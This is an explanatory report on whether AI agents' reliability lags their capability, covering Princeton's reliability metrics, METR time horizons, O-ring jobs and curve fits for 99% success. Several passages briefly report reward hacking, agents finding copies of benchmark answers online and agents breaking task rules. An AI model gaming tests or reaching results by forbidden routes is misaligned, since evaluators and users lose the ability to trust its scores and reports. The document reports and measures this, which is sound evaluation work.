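Karpathy gave a different reason for delay in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He thought agents would take about a decade to work properly, partly because they lacked continual learning and could not handle images and other media well enough. He also drew on his years developing self-driving cars at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. His team had gained perhaps two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years.

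This arithmetic fits Karpathy's estimate of a decade, but he said he based it on 15 years of experience and intuition. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade was far too long because many of the obstacles looked quickly solvable. The nines also don't imply a ceiling on reliability. Each one cuts failures to a tenth, so a constant amount of work per nine means that errors fall exponentially with effort. Companies that keep increasing their effort would gain each nine faster than the last.

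Wiblin recounts that two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and compared the agents to an "alien tool". Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning in the meantime, so the reversal is strong evidence that agents did not need it to become useful. It is also a reason to give less weight to intuitions about progress over decades, even those of an experienced engineer.

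The reversal is much weaker evidence about how much work each nine of reliability takes. Programmers can test an agent's code and discard what fails, so one or two nines may be enough to transform their work. A driverless car needs many more because its passengers can't undo a crash. Karpathy's December remarks were about programming with a person still in charge, and a company that wanted to leave agents unsupervised would still have to achieve the remaining nines.

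## The case that reliability is a separate and slower quantity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that an AI's capability and reliability are different quantities and that reliability is improving more slowly. If they are right, AI could be capable of doing a job years before anyone can let it work unsupervised. Their argument, unlike Marcus's and LeCun's, doesn't require AI to lack any particular ability. An agent that handles the same refund request correctly four times out of five can evidently do the task, but an airline would still have to check its work.

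In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's adoption of those products. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades even if methods advance quickly, partly because a "capability-reliability gap" slows product development wherever errors have serious consequences. A forecaster could therefore accept Legg's odds on Minimal AGI by 2028 and still expect most offices in 2035 to look much as they do now.

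### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gap. They looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and found four recurring concerns, which they divided into 12 metrics.

| Dimension | What its metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
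| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure called the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

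The outcome-consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent correctly approves a refund in three of five identical runs and denies it in the other two, *p* is 0.6 and the task's score is 0.04. Four successes would score 0.36 and five would score 1. Five failures would also score 1, because the metric is meant to measure repeatability regardless of accuracy. Agent A from the earlier example, which always solves the same half of its tasks, would get a perfect score. Agent B, which solves every task half the time, would score about 0.2 over five runs, because some tasks would by chance have mostly successes or mostly failures.

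An earlier version of the paper miscalculated this metric by giving zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes out of five. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the team corrected this error and closed several loopholes that let agents find the answers to one of the benchmarks, including copies of the answers on public websites.

Reliability engineers usually want something stricter than a set of scores. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated conditions under which it holds, and evidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree in principle, but failure and conditions are hard to define for an agent that may meet almost any web page or request and can reach the right result by a forbidden route. They therefore offer their metrics as a working substitute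 until the field settles these definitions. Pan and colleagues add that evidence about a system may no longer hold after its model, prompt or tools change. Rapid progress could therefore widen the gap between the two dates, since a company that replaces its model every few months has to keep rebuilding its evidence.

### Two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent acts as an airline customer service representative who can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

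The team ran each task five times. It also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, and another AI model searched the transcripts for rule violations.

Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, which is more open-ended. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide the disasters of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

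Some dimensions of reliability improved faster than others. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, but several lost accuracy when someone reworded the request. Consistency improved little. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

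The airline-task scores below illustrate the pattern in two OpenAI models. They come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
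| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.95 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 failed about half as often as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency hardly rose. Its calibration, discrimination and tolerance of rewording improved a great deal, so only some aspects of reliability were slow to improve. The model was also much less consistent on open-ended work, with an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA compared with 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

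On GAIA, newer models' confidence estimates matched their overall success rates more closely, but were not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A company that hoped to have staff check only the low-confidence answers would have gained little from two years of progress.

The test does not cover GPT-6 or other models released since the middle of the year. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) provides some newer evidence on consistency, from repeated runs of 50 tasks under identical conditions. The share of tasks on which results varied ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Better results on some tasks cancelled out worse results on others, so the average score hardly changed, and comparing averages alone would have missed the inconsistency.

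### How separate the two quantities are

The published scores are less independent of accuracy than the argument requires. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton tracker, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Most of this correlation comes from predictability, which the team measures with the Brier score. On the paper's scale, an agent that always states 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent seems more predictable whenever it becomes more accurate. Consistency is better evidence that reliability is a separate quantity, because its correlation with accuracy is only about 0.54. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses the same family of metrics but keeps them separate, and recommends setting minimum results before testing begins.

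Whether reliability improves more slowly than accuracy also depends on how one compares their scales. From the lowest score on the tracker to the highest, accuracy rises from 17% to 80%, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability started much closer to its maximum. The gap between the score and its maximum shrinks by 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by far less than in the raw scores.

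The consistency metric can fall even when an agent improves. If an agent goes from no successes in five runs to three, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the improved agent. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, with 13% of answers right, and the most accurate, with 79%, both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. The first mostly repeats its failures and the second its successes, so the metric is a poor guide to usefulness. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately remove accuracy from it because agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. That makes sense for an engineer looking for faults, but a forecaster who wants to know when AI can work alone would do better with pass^5, which counts only repeated success.

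A difference in settings may also hide some recent progress. The team turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output wherever it could, but users can't do this with reasoning models, so those ran on their default settings. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so part of their inconsistency could come from randomness that the team had turned off in the older models.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a narrow slice of what agents do. With 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the score by almost four percentage points. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons suggest steadier improvement. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one harness, and a different one can change the results considerably. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing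 published research, when the group replaced its own harness with one that used Claude Code. After also correcting some grading errors, the group declared the benchmark solved.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) measured reliability on CORE-Bench and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, as the trend forecasters would expect. But while 93% of runs succeeded, the agents' average stated confidence was only 32%. Anyone who relied on stated confidence to decide which runs to check would have wasted most of their effort on runs that had succeeded.

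Some critics argue that enough capability makes reliability redundant, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. The consistency formula partly supports this. An agent with average accuracy *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 99% it must be at least 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect agent, but reply that today's agents are far from perfect. They expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future, probably, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This second point is weak, because a harder benchmark lowers an agent's score without making the agent any less dependable at the jobs it could already do.

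In *New Paper*, a blog post about their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that reliability will remain an issue for high-stakes, unsupervised work until agents reach 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and that agents based on language models are not on track to do so. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since extending the trend they measured in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years. They reject that extrapolation because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, much as Karpathy does, but their experiments do not test this.

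They also leave open whether general methods will improve every dimension together or whether each will need painstaking work of its own. Wiblin's account of coding agents supports the first possibility. The uneven progress in the Princeton scores fits the second better, and the authors suspect that calibration and safety improved because companies targeted them in training. Even if each dimension does need its own work, the wait need not be long, because companies could target consistency next.

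### Weak links in a job

How long a weakness delays automation depends partly on how the tasks in a job fit together. Economists call a job an O-ring job when one bad task spoils the whole result. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas traces the idea to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer and gives the example of a cook who follows most, but not all, of the steps in a recipe.

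Suppose a job has five tasks, and the result is acceptable only if all five go well. An AI succeeds at each of the first four 80% of the time and at the fifth 60% of the time. A person succeeds at the fifth 95% of the time. A later model does the first four perfectly but is no better at the fifth.

| | AI alone | AI with a person on the fifth task | Gain from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 25% | 39% | 14 points |
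| Later model | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

The AI has improved greatly and can do four-fifths of the job perfectly, yet the employer now has more reason to keep the person. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach the same conclusion with a formal model, in which automation can raise workers' income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They argue that the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

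The person's advantage can also vanish quickly. If the next model reaches 95% on the fifth task, the AI alone can do the whole job as well as the pair could. Gans and Goldfarb find that employers may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even if AI improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) adds that it may make sense for a firm to give AI a step that people do better, if AI already does the steps on either side. Weak links can therefore delay the automation of a job and then make it abrupt. A forecaster could easily mistake slow adoption in the meantime for slow progress in AI.

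The same reasoning applies to whole economies. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks that still depend on people hold back growth. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also mentions a model in which growth can still become explosive if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. A tenfold limit is still far above the rough doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic.

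### The self-driving precedent

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a long wait between an impressive demonstration and unsupervised use. In 1995 a minivan built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a journey across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 15 years after the desert race and 25 years after the minivan's journey. By September 2026 it offered them in 14 US cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

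Waymo's service grew fast once it was dependable enough to sell. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. But some awkward failures remained. Federal regulators were investigating how the cars behaved around school buses, and San Francisco was worried about stuck vehicles that police or firefighters sometimes had to deal with.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to the harm that mistakes can cause during development. The AI program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours because it could lose millions of games against itself without hurting anyone. A self-driving car company also improves its system by collecting experience, but it can put more cars in harder conditions only when the existing ones are safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a milder version of this limit applies to agents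 that book travel or serve customers.

The 25 years are still a poor estimate of how long other kinds of AI will need. The 1995 minivan could follow a highway but could not have handled city traffic, so engineers spent much of that time adding abilities as well as making existing ones reliable. They also did most of the early work before modern neural networks existed.

The cause of the delay in driverless cars is a better guide to other AI timelines than its length. A coding agent can harmlessly fail thousands of times overnight in a copy of a company's software, so Automated Coder could arrive without nearly as long a delay. The precedent matters more for forecasts that require AI to replace people in every occupation, because in some jobs, such as surgery, a mistake during training or use can do permanent harm.

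## The measured gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding usually

METR's time horizons are a more direct test of whether reliability lags behind capability than self-driving cars are. If reliability were improving more slowly than capability, models' 80% horizons should fall further behind their 50% horizons over time.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

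Researchers timed skilled professionals attempting most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human times. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. On this curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) at a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. Here *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is a slope that measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%. Setting the odds to *p*/(1 − *p*) and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any probability *p*:

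horizon at *p* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β*)

At an 80% success rate, the odds of success are four to one, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. If *β* is 2/3, the fraction is an eighth, because 4^1.5 = 8, and the same model would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

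### A delay of about a year

Kwa and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. A fourfold gap is two doublings and a sixfold gap is about 2.6. Because both horizons grew at nearly the same rate, the delay between them stayed roughly fixed, with the 80% horizon reaching any given length about 13 to 17 months after the 50% horizon did.

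The gap has since looked wider. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, collected METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from an analysis for METR by the statistician Alexander Barry, after METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 times |
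| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 10 times |

However, the doublings have also become faster. On an enlarged set of 228 tasks, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. An eightfold gap, near the middle of the range in the table, is three doublings, which take about 13 months at that pace. The delay is therefore no longer than in the 2025 paper, even though the gap is wider.

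Actual release dates give a similar answer. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. On these figures, a forecaster who thinks AI must succeed at software tasks 80% of the time, rather than half the time, would add about a year to the date.

This evidence favours the trend forecasters over Narayanan and Kapoor, since a constant delay is a much smaller obstacle than slower growth. But the two horizons are not independent measurements. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, points out that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of a model's results separately. Better performance on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". METR first calculated it to check that its choice of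 50% did not affect the trend.

### Failures on trivial tasks

Opus 4.6 failed some tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all those failures to successes and refitted the curve, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the model now had a strictly better record. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

A few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower because the fitting procedure heavily penalizes results that the curve gave a low probability. The penalty for each result is the negative logarithm of that probability. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% adds a penalty of 0.7, while a failure at 99.9% adds 6.9, ten times as much. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so it incurs large penalties for failures there.

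A shallower curve lowers the predicted success rates on fairly short tasks, which reduces the 80% horizon, and raises them on long tasks, which increases the 50% horizon. Results on very long tasks would normally limit the increase in the 50% horizon, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Barry found that the same change to the short tasks made little difference to the 50% horizons of other models.

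With the trivial failures removed, the gap for Opus 4.6 is only about fourfold, so most of the apparent widening since 2025 comes from short tasks. The failures were real, and a user who delegates hundreds of small jobs would notice them. But they are weak evidence of whether Opus 4.6 can be trusted with a task of one or two hours, which is how most readers would interpret an 80% horizon. People fail trivial tasks too, perhaps once per 100 or 200 attempts, according to research that Barry mentions. Allowing for one failure in 200 narrows the gap only from about tenfold to about ninefold, which suggests that Opus 4.6 failed short tasks more often than that.

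Barry also tried giving every model the same slope, which makes the gap the same for every model. This version best predicted the results Barry had held back from the fitting, so the differences between the models' individual slopes are probably mostly noise. After a further adjustment for errors in the task lengths, the gap was about fivefold (7 hours 51 minutes versus 1 hour 30 minutes for Opus 4.6). METR's data therefore give little reason to think that the gap has really doubled since o3.

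OpenAI's internal figures leave more room for a real change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's formula applies to these figures, the slope fell from about 1 to about 0.66, and the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widened from fourfold to eightfold. This calculation uses only two length ranges, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned what to delegate. But it fits Naam's observation that OpenAI's agents have been quite slow to reach 80% success on longer tasks.

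### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 50% of the time on the other half, for an average of about 75%. On a task midway in difficulty between the two groups, a curve like METR's would predict a 91% success rate. The model therefore has an 80% horizon of at least an hour if 80% refers to a task of average difficulty, but not if it refers to a task chosen at random.

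Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model that gives each task its own difficulty. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss obtained 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty, but only 48 seconds for a random task. Moss argued that METR was in effect reporting the horizon for a task of average difficulty, and that the horizon for a random task, which matters more to users, was about a tenth of METR's figures.

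Kwa replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the second kind. METR fits its curve to the results of every attempt at tasks of a given length, both easy and hard, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. Moss conceded that METR was not measuring tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that its method exactly matched either definition.

Barry had built a similar model that also used random tasks, and it gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long. Barry guessed that Moss had mixed tasks that people had timed with tasks whose lengths researchers had only estimated. Errors in those estimates would then look like differences in difficulty. This is plausible, since Barry recalled hearing that, for tasks with both, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

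The dispute affects forecast dates. If growth stays exponential, Moss's model puts the 50% horizon at one month of work in September 2028. The 80% horizon reaches that length five months later, in February 2029, for tasks of average difficulty, and 25 months later, in October 2030, for random tasks. If growth accelerates instead, which fits METR's data equally well, the longer delay shrinks to 14 months. Barry's result suggests that 25 months is too long even for random tasks, but neither model has good enough data on how long the tasks take humans to settle the matter.

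Errors in the human times also widen the gap directly. If some "two-hour" tasks really take 30 minutes and others really take eight hours, success will seem to depend less on length than it does, and the curve will be too shallow, as it is when a model fails trivial tasks. Barry tried to remove this effect by adding more noise to the data and extrapolating backwards. With METR's standard curve, the estimates for Opus 4.6 became 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a sixfold gap. Barry stresses that the method is very uncertain, but the result is close to the gap in the 2025 paper.

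The time humans take on a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

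The same unevenness can distort the gap between horizons. If a model's 80% horizon is three minutes and its 50% horizon is 30 minutes, the gap looks large but covers only a small difference in difficulty. Comparing the gaps of old and new models is therefore unwise, even when the estimates are precise. Allowing for the flat stretch improved Nguyen and Fithian's predictions mainly for models of the GPT-4 era, which had 50% horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their curves nearly match the simpler one, so their work does not overturn the recent trend.

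### Random slips and fixed blind spots

METR's repeated runs help show whether models fail through random slips, like agent B in the earlier example, which has a 50% chance of solving each task, or through blind spots, like agent A, which always fails the same half of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, with either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run's result depended only on the model and the task's length.

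METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a clearer example. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run at about a third of the tasks, failed on every run at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5^6). At this length, GPT-5 is much more like agent A than agent B.

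Retrying therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its overall success rate is 50% on one attempt and would rise only to about 67% even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to check them. To reach 80% at this length, GPT-5 would have to solve some of the tasks it always failed.

Even without any random slips, GPT-5 would have scored below 80% on these tasks, so a longer 80% horizon in METR's data mostly reflects a wider range of tasks that a model can do. The 80% horizon is therefore poor evidence about whether an agent repeats its successes, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's concern. The similar growth of METR's two horizons does not refute their claim that consistency improves slowly.

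Six failures in a row also do not prove that a task is beyond a model. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 74% chance of failing six times in a row. Where checking costs little, a company can run hundreds of attempts and may get a solution to a task that the model failed in all six of METR's runs.

A new model can succeed at tasks its predecessor always failed. Barry compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about two and a half months later, on six public tasks that the older model did not always solve. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at training a small language model to chat, which Opus 4.5 had always failed to do. On a task of finding a formula to fit data, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%. Both models always failed another of the tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 seems especially good at this kind of optimization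 work.

The kinds of failure also change between models. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 runs, and o1 did so in two. The number of runs abandoned too early rose from eight to 16, though o1's failures were on harder tasks. Marcus and LeCun's argument depends on a weakness that persists across many generations of models, and METR's software tasks provide little evidence of one.

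### Too few long tasks

By 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for only five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. It does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because that would require many more tasks.

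Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the range of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To set an upper limit, the method needs tasks that a model can't do as well as tasks it can. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. A handful of tasks can also change the result substantially. When Barry left out the public tasks, the model's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

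The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If those times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affected every task by the same factor would not change the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so the estimated delay of about a year would stay the same.

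Reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task, sometimes occurs and adds another source of doubt. METR uses AI and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review to decide whether to change the scores. Because there are so few long tasks, those decisions could noticeably change a leading model's horizon. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November should make it easier to find an upper limit, but people will have to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes a human.

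## Extrapolating to very high reliability

METR's 80% horizon trails its 50% horizon by about a year, but an agent that fails one job in five still needs supervision. An employer who wants 99% success will have to wait longer. METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon, so forecasters have to extend a curve beyond most of the data. Two curves that fit METR's results reasonably well imply waits of about two and four years.

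### Half-lives and the 99% horizon

In the simplest model, an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a skilled person would take. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, using one adjustable number instead of two.

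A constant hazard rate gives each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and three-hour tasks an eighth of the time, because it has to get through every hour without a fatal error. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. Setting this to *p* and solving for *t* gives:

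horizon at *p* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about 1/69 of it. Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

METR's curve implies a much shorter 99% horizon. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is ten times its 80% horizon, so in the curve's formula 4^(1/*β*) = 10 and 1/*β* is 1.66. At 99% success the odds are 99 to one, and 99^1.66 is about 2,100. The 99% horizon would therefore be 1/2,100 of the 50% horizon, or about 21 seconds.

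Closing a 69-fold gap takes 6.1 doublings, and a 2,100-fold gap takes 11. To convert these into waiting times, the table assumes that horizons keep doubling every 131 days and that the curves keep their shape.

| Curve | Gap between 50% and 80% | 99% horizon as a share of 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.1 times | 1/69 | 2.2 years |
| METR's curve, fourfold gap | 4 times | 1/99 | 2.4 years |
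| METR's curve, sixfold gap | 6 times | 1/380 | 3.1 years |
| METR's curve, tenfold gap | 10 times | 1/2,100 | 3.9 years |

The doubling time is the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the choice of curve, including its slope. Without Opus 4.6's failures on trivial tasks, its gap is only about fourfold, and METR's curve gives nearly the same delay as Ord's. The four-year figure therefore depends heavily on a handful of trivial tasks.

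Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, adds about 14 months if the chance of failure per unit of time is constant, and about two years on METR's curve with the tenfold gap. Ord originally estimated longer delays, about four years for 99% and six for 99.9%, because horizons were then doubling only every seven months.

### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) doubted that the hazard rate was constant, since hazards in biology rarely are. People's risk of death is high in infancy, then low for a long period, then rises. He refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival and wear, in which the chance of success is e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*). Here *s* sets the time scale and *κ* sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if *κ* is 1 and rises if *κ* is above 1, as with a car part that wears out. If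 *κ* is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

Every model had a *κ* below 1, with the best ones between 0.6 and 0.9. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but *κ* showed no clear trend with size. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

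Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard raises an agent's success rate on tasks longer than its 50% horizon but lowers it on shorter tasks, where very high reliability is measured. With a *κ* of 0.6, an agent completes tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon 35% of the time, instead of 25%. On tasks 1/69 as long as that horizon, it succeeds 95% of the time, instead of 99%. Its 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of its 50% horizon, so the 99% horizon reaches a given length 3.7 years after the 50% horizon does.

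The data do not favour either two-parameter curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted the other seven better. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but diverge outside that range. In the fits that Ord compared, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve, which would add about a year and a half to the delay. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 such tasks, and METR has 228 tasks of all lengths.

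Dates based on 50% success largely avoid this problem because all the curves are close together in the middle of the data. In an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, Pranay Mahendrakar argued that the 50% trend barely depends on which account of failure is right, while every high-reliability forecast does. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Mahendrakar holds that the competing accounts describe different levels of the same data, and recommends that evaluators publish how much success rates, measured over repeated attempts, vary across tasks.

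Zhao showed in November that a horizon curve cannot settle the dispute over falling hazards. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It completes 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. The hazard is constant on every task, but it appears to fall because a single half-life that matched the first figure would predict only 8% at eight hours. Nearly all the successes at eight hours come from the tasks with the longer half-life.

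Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that a suitable mixture of constant hazards would produce exactly METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Mixtures of rising hazards can also produce that curve. Better measurements of the curve would not distinguish the two explanations, because it compares different tasks and does not track an agent's progress through a single task.

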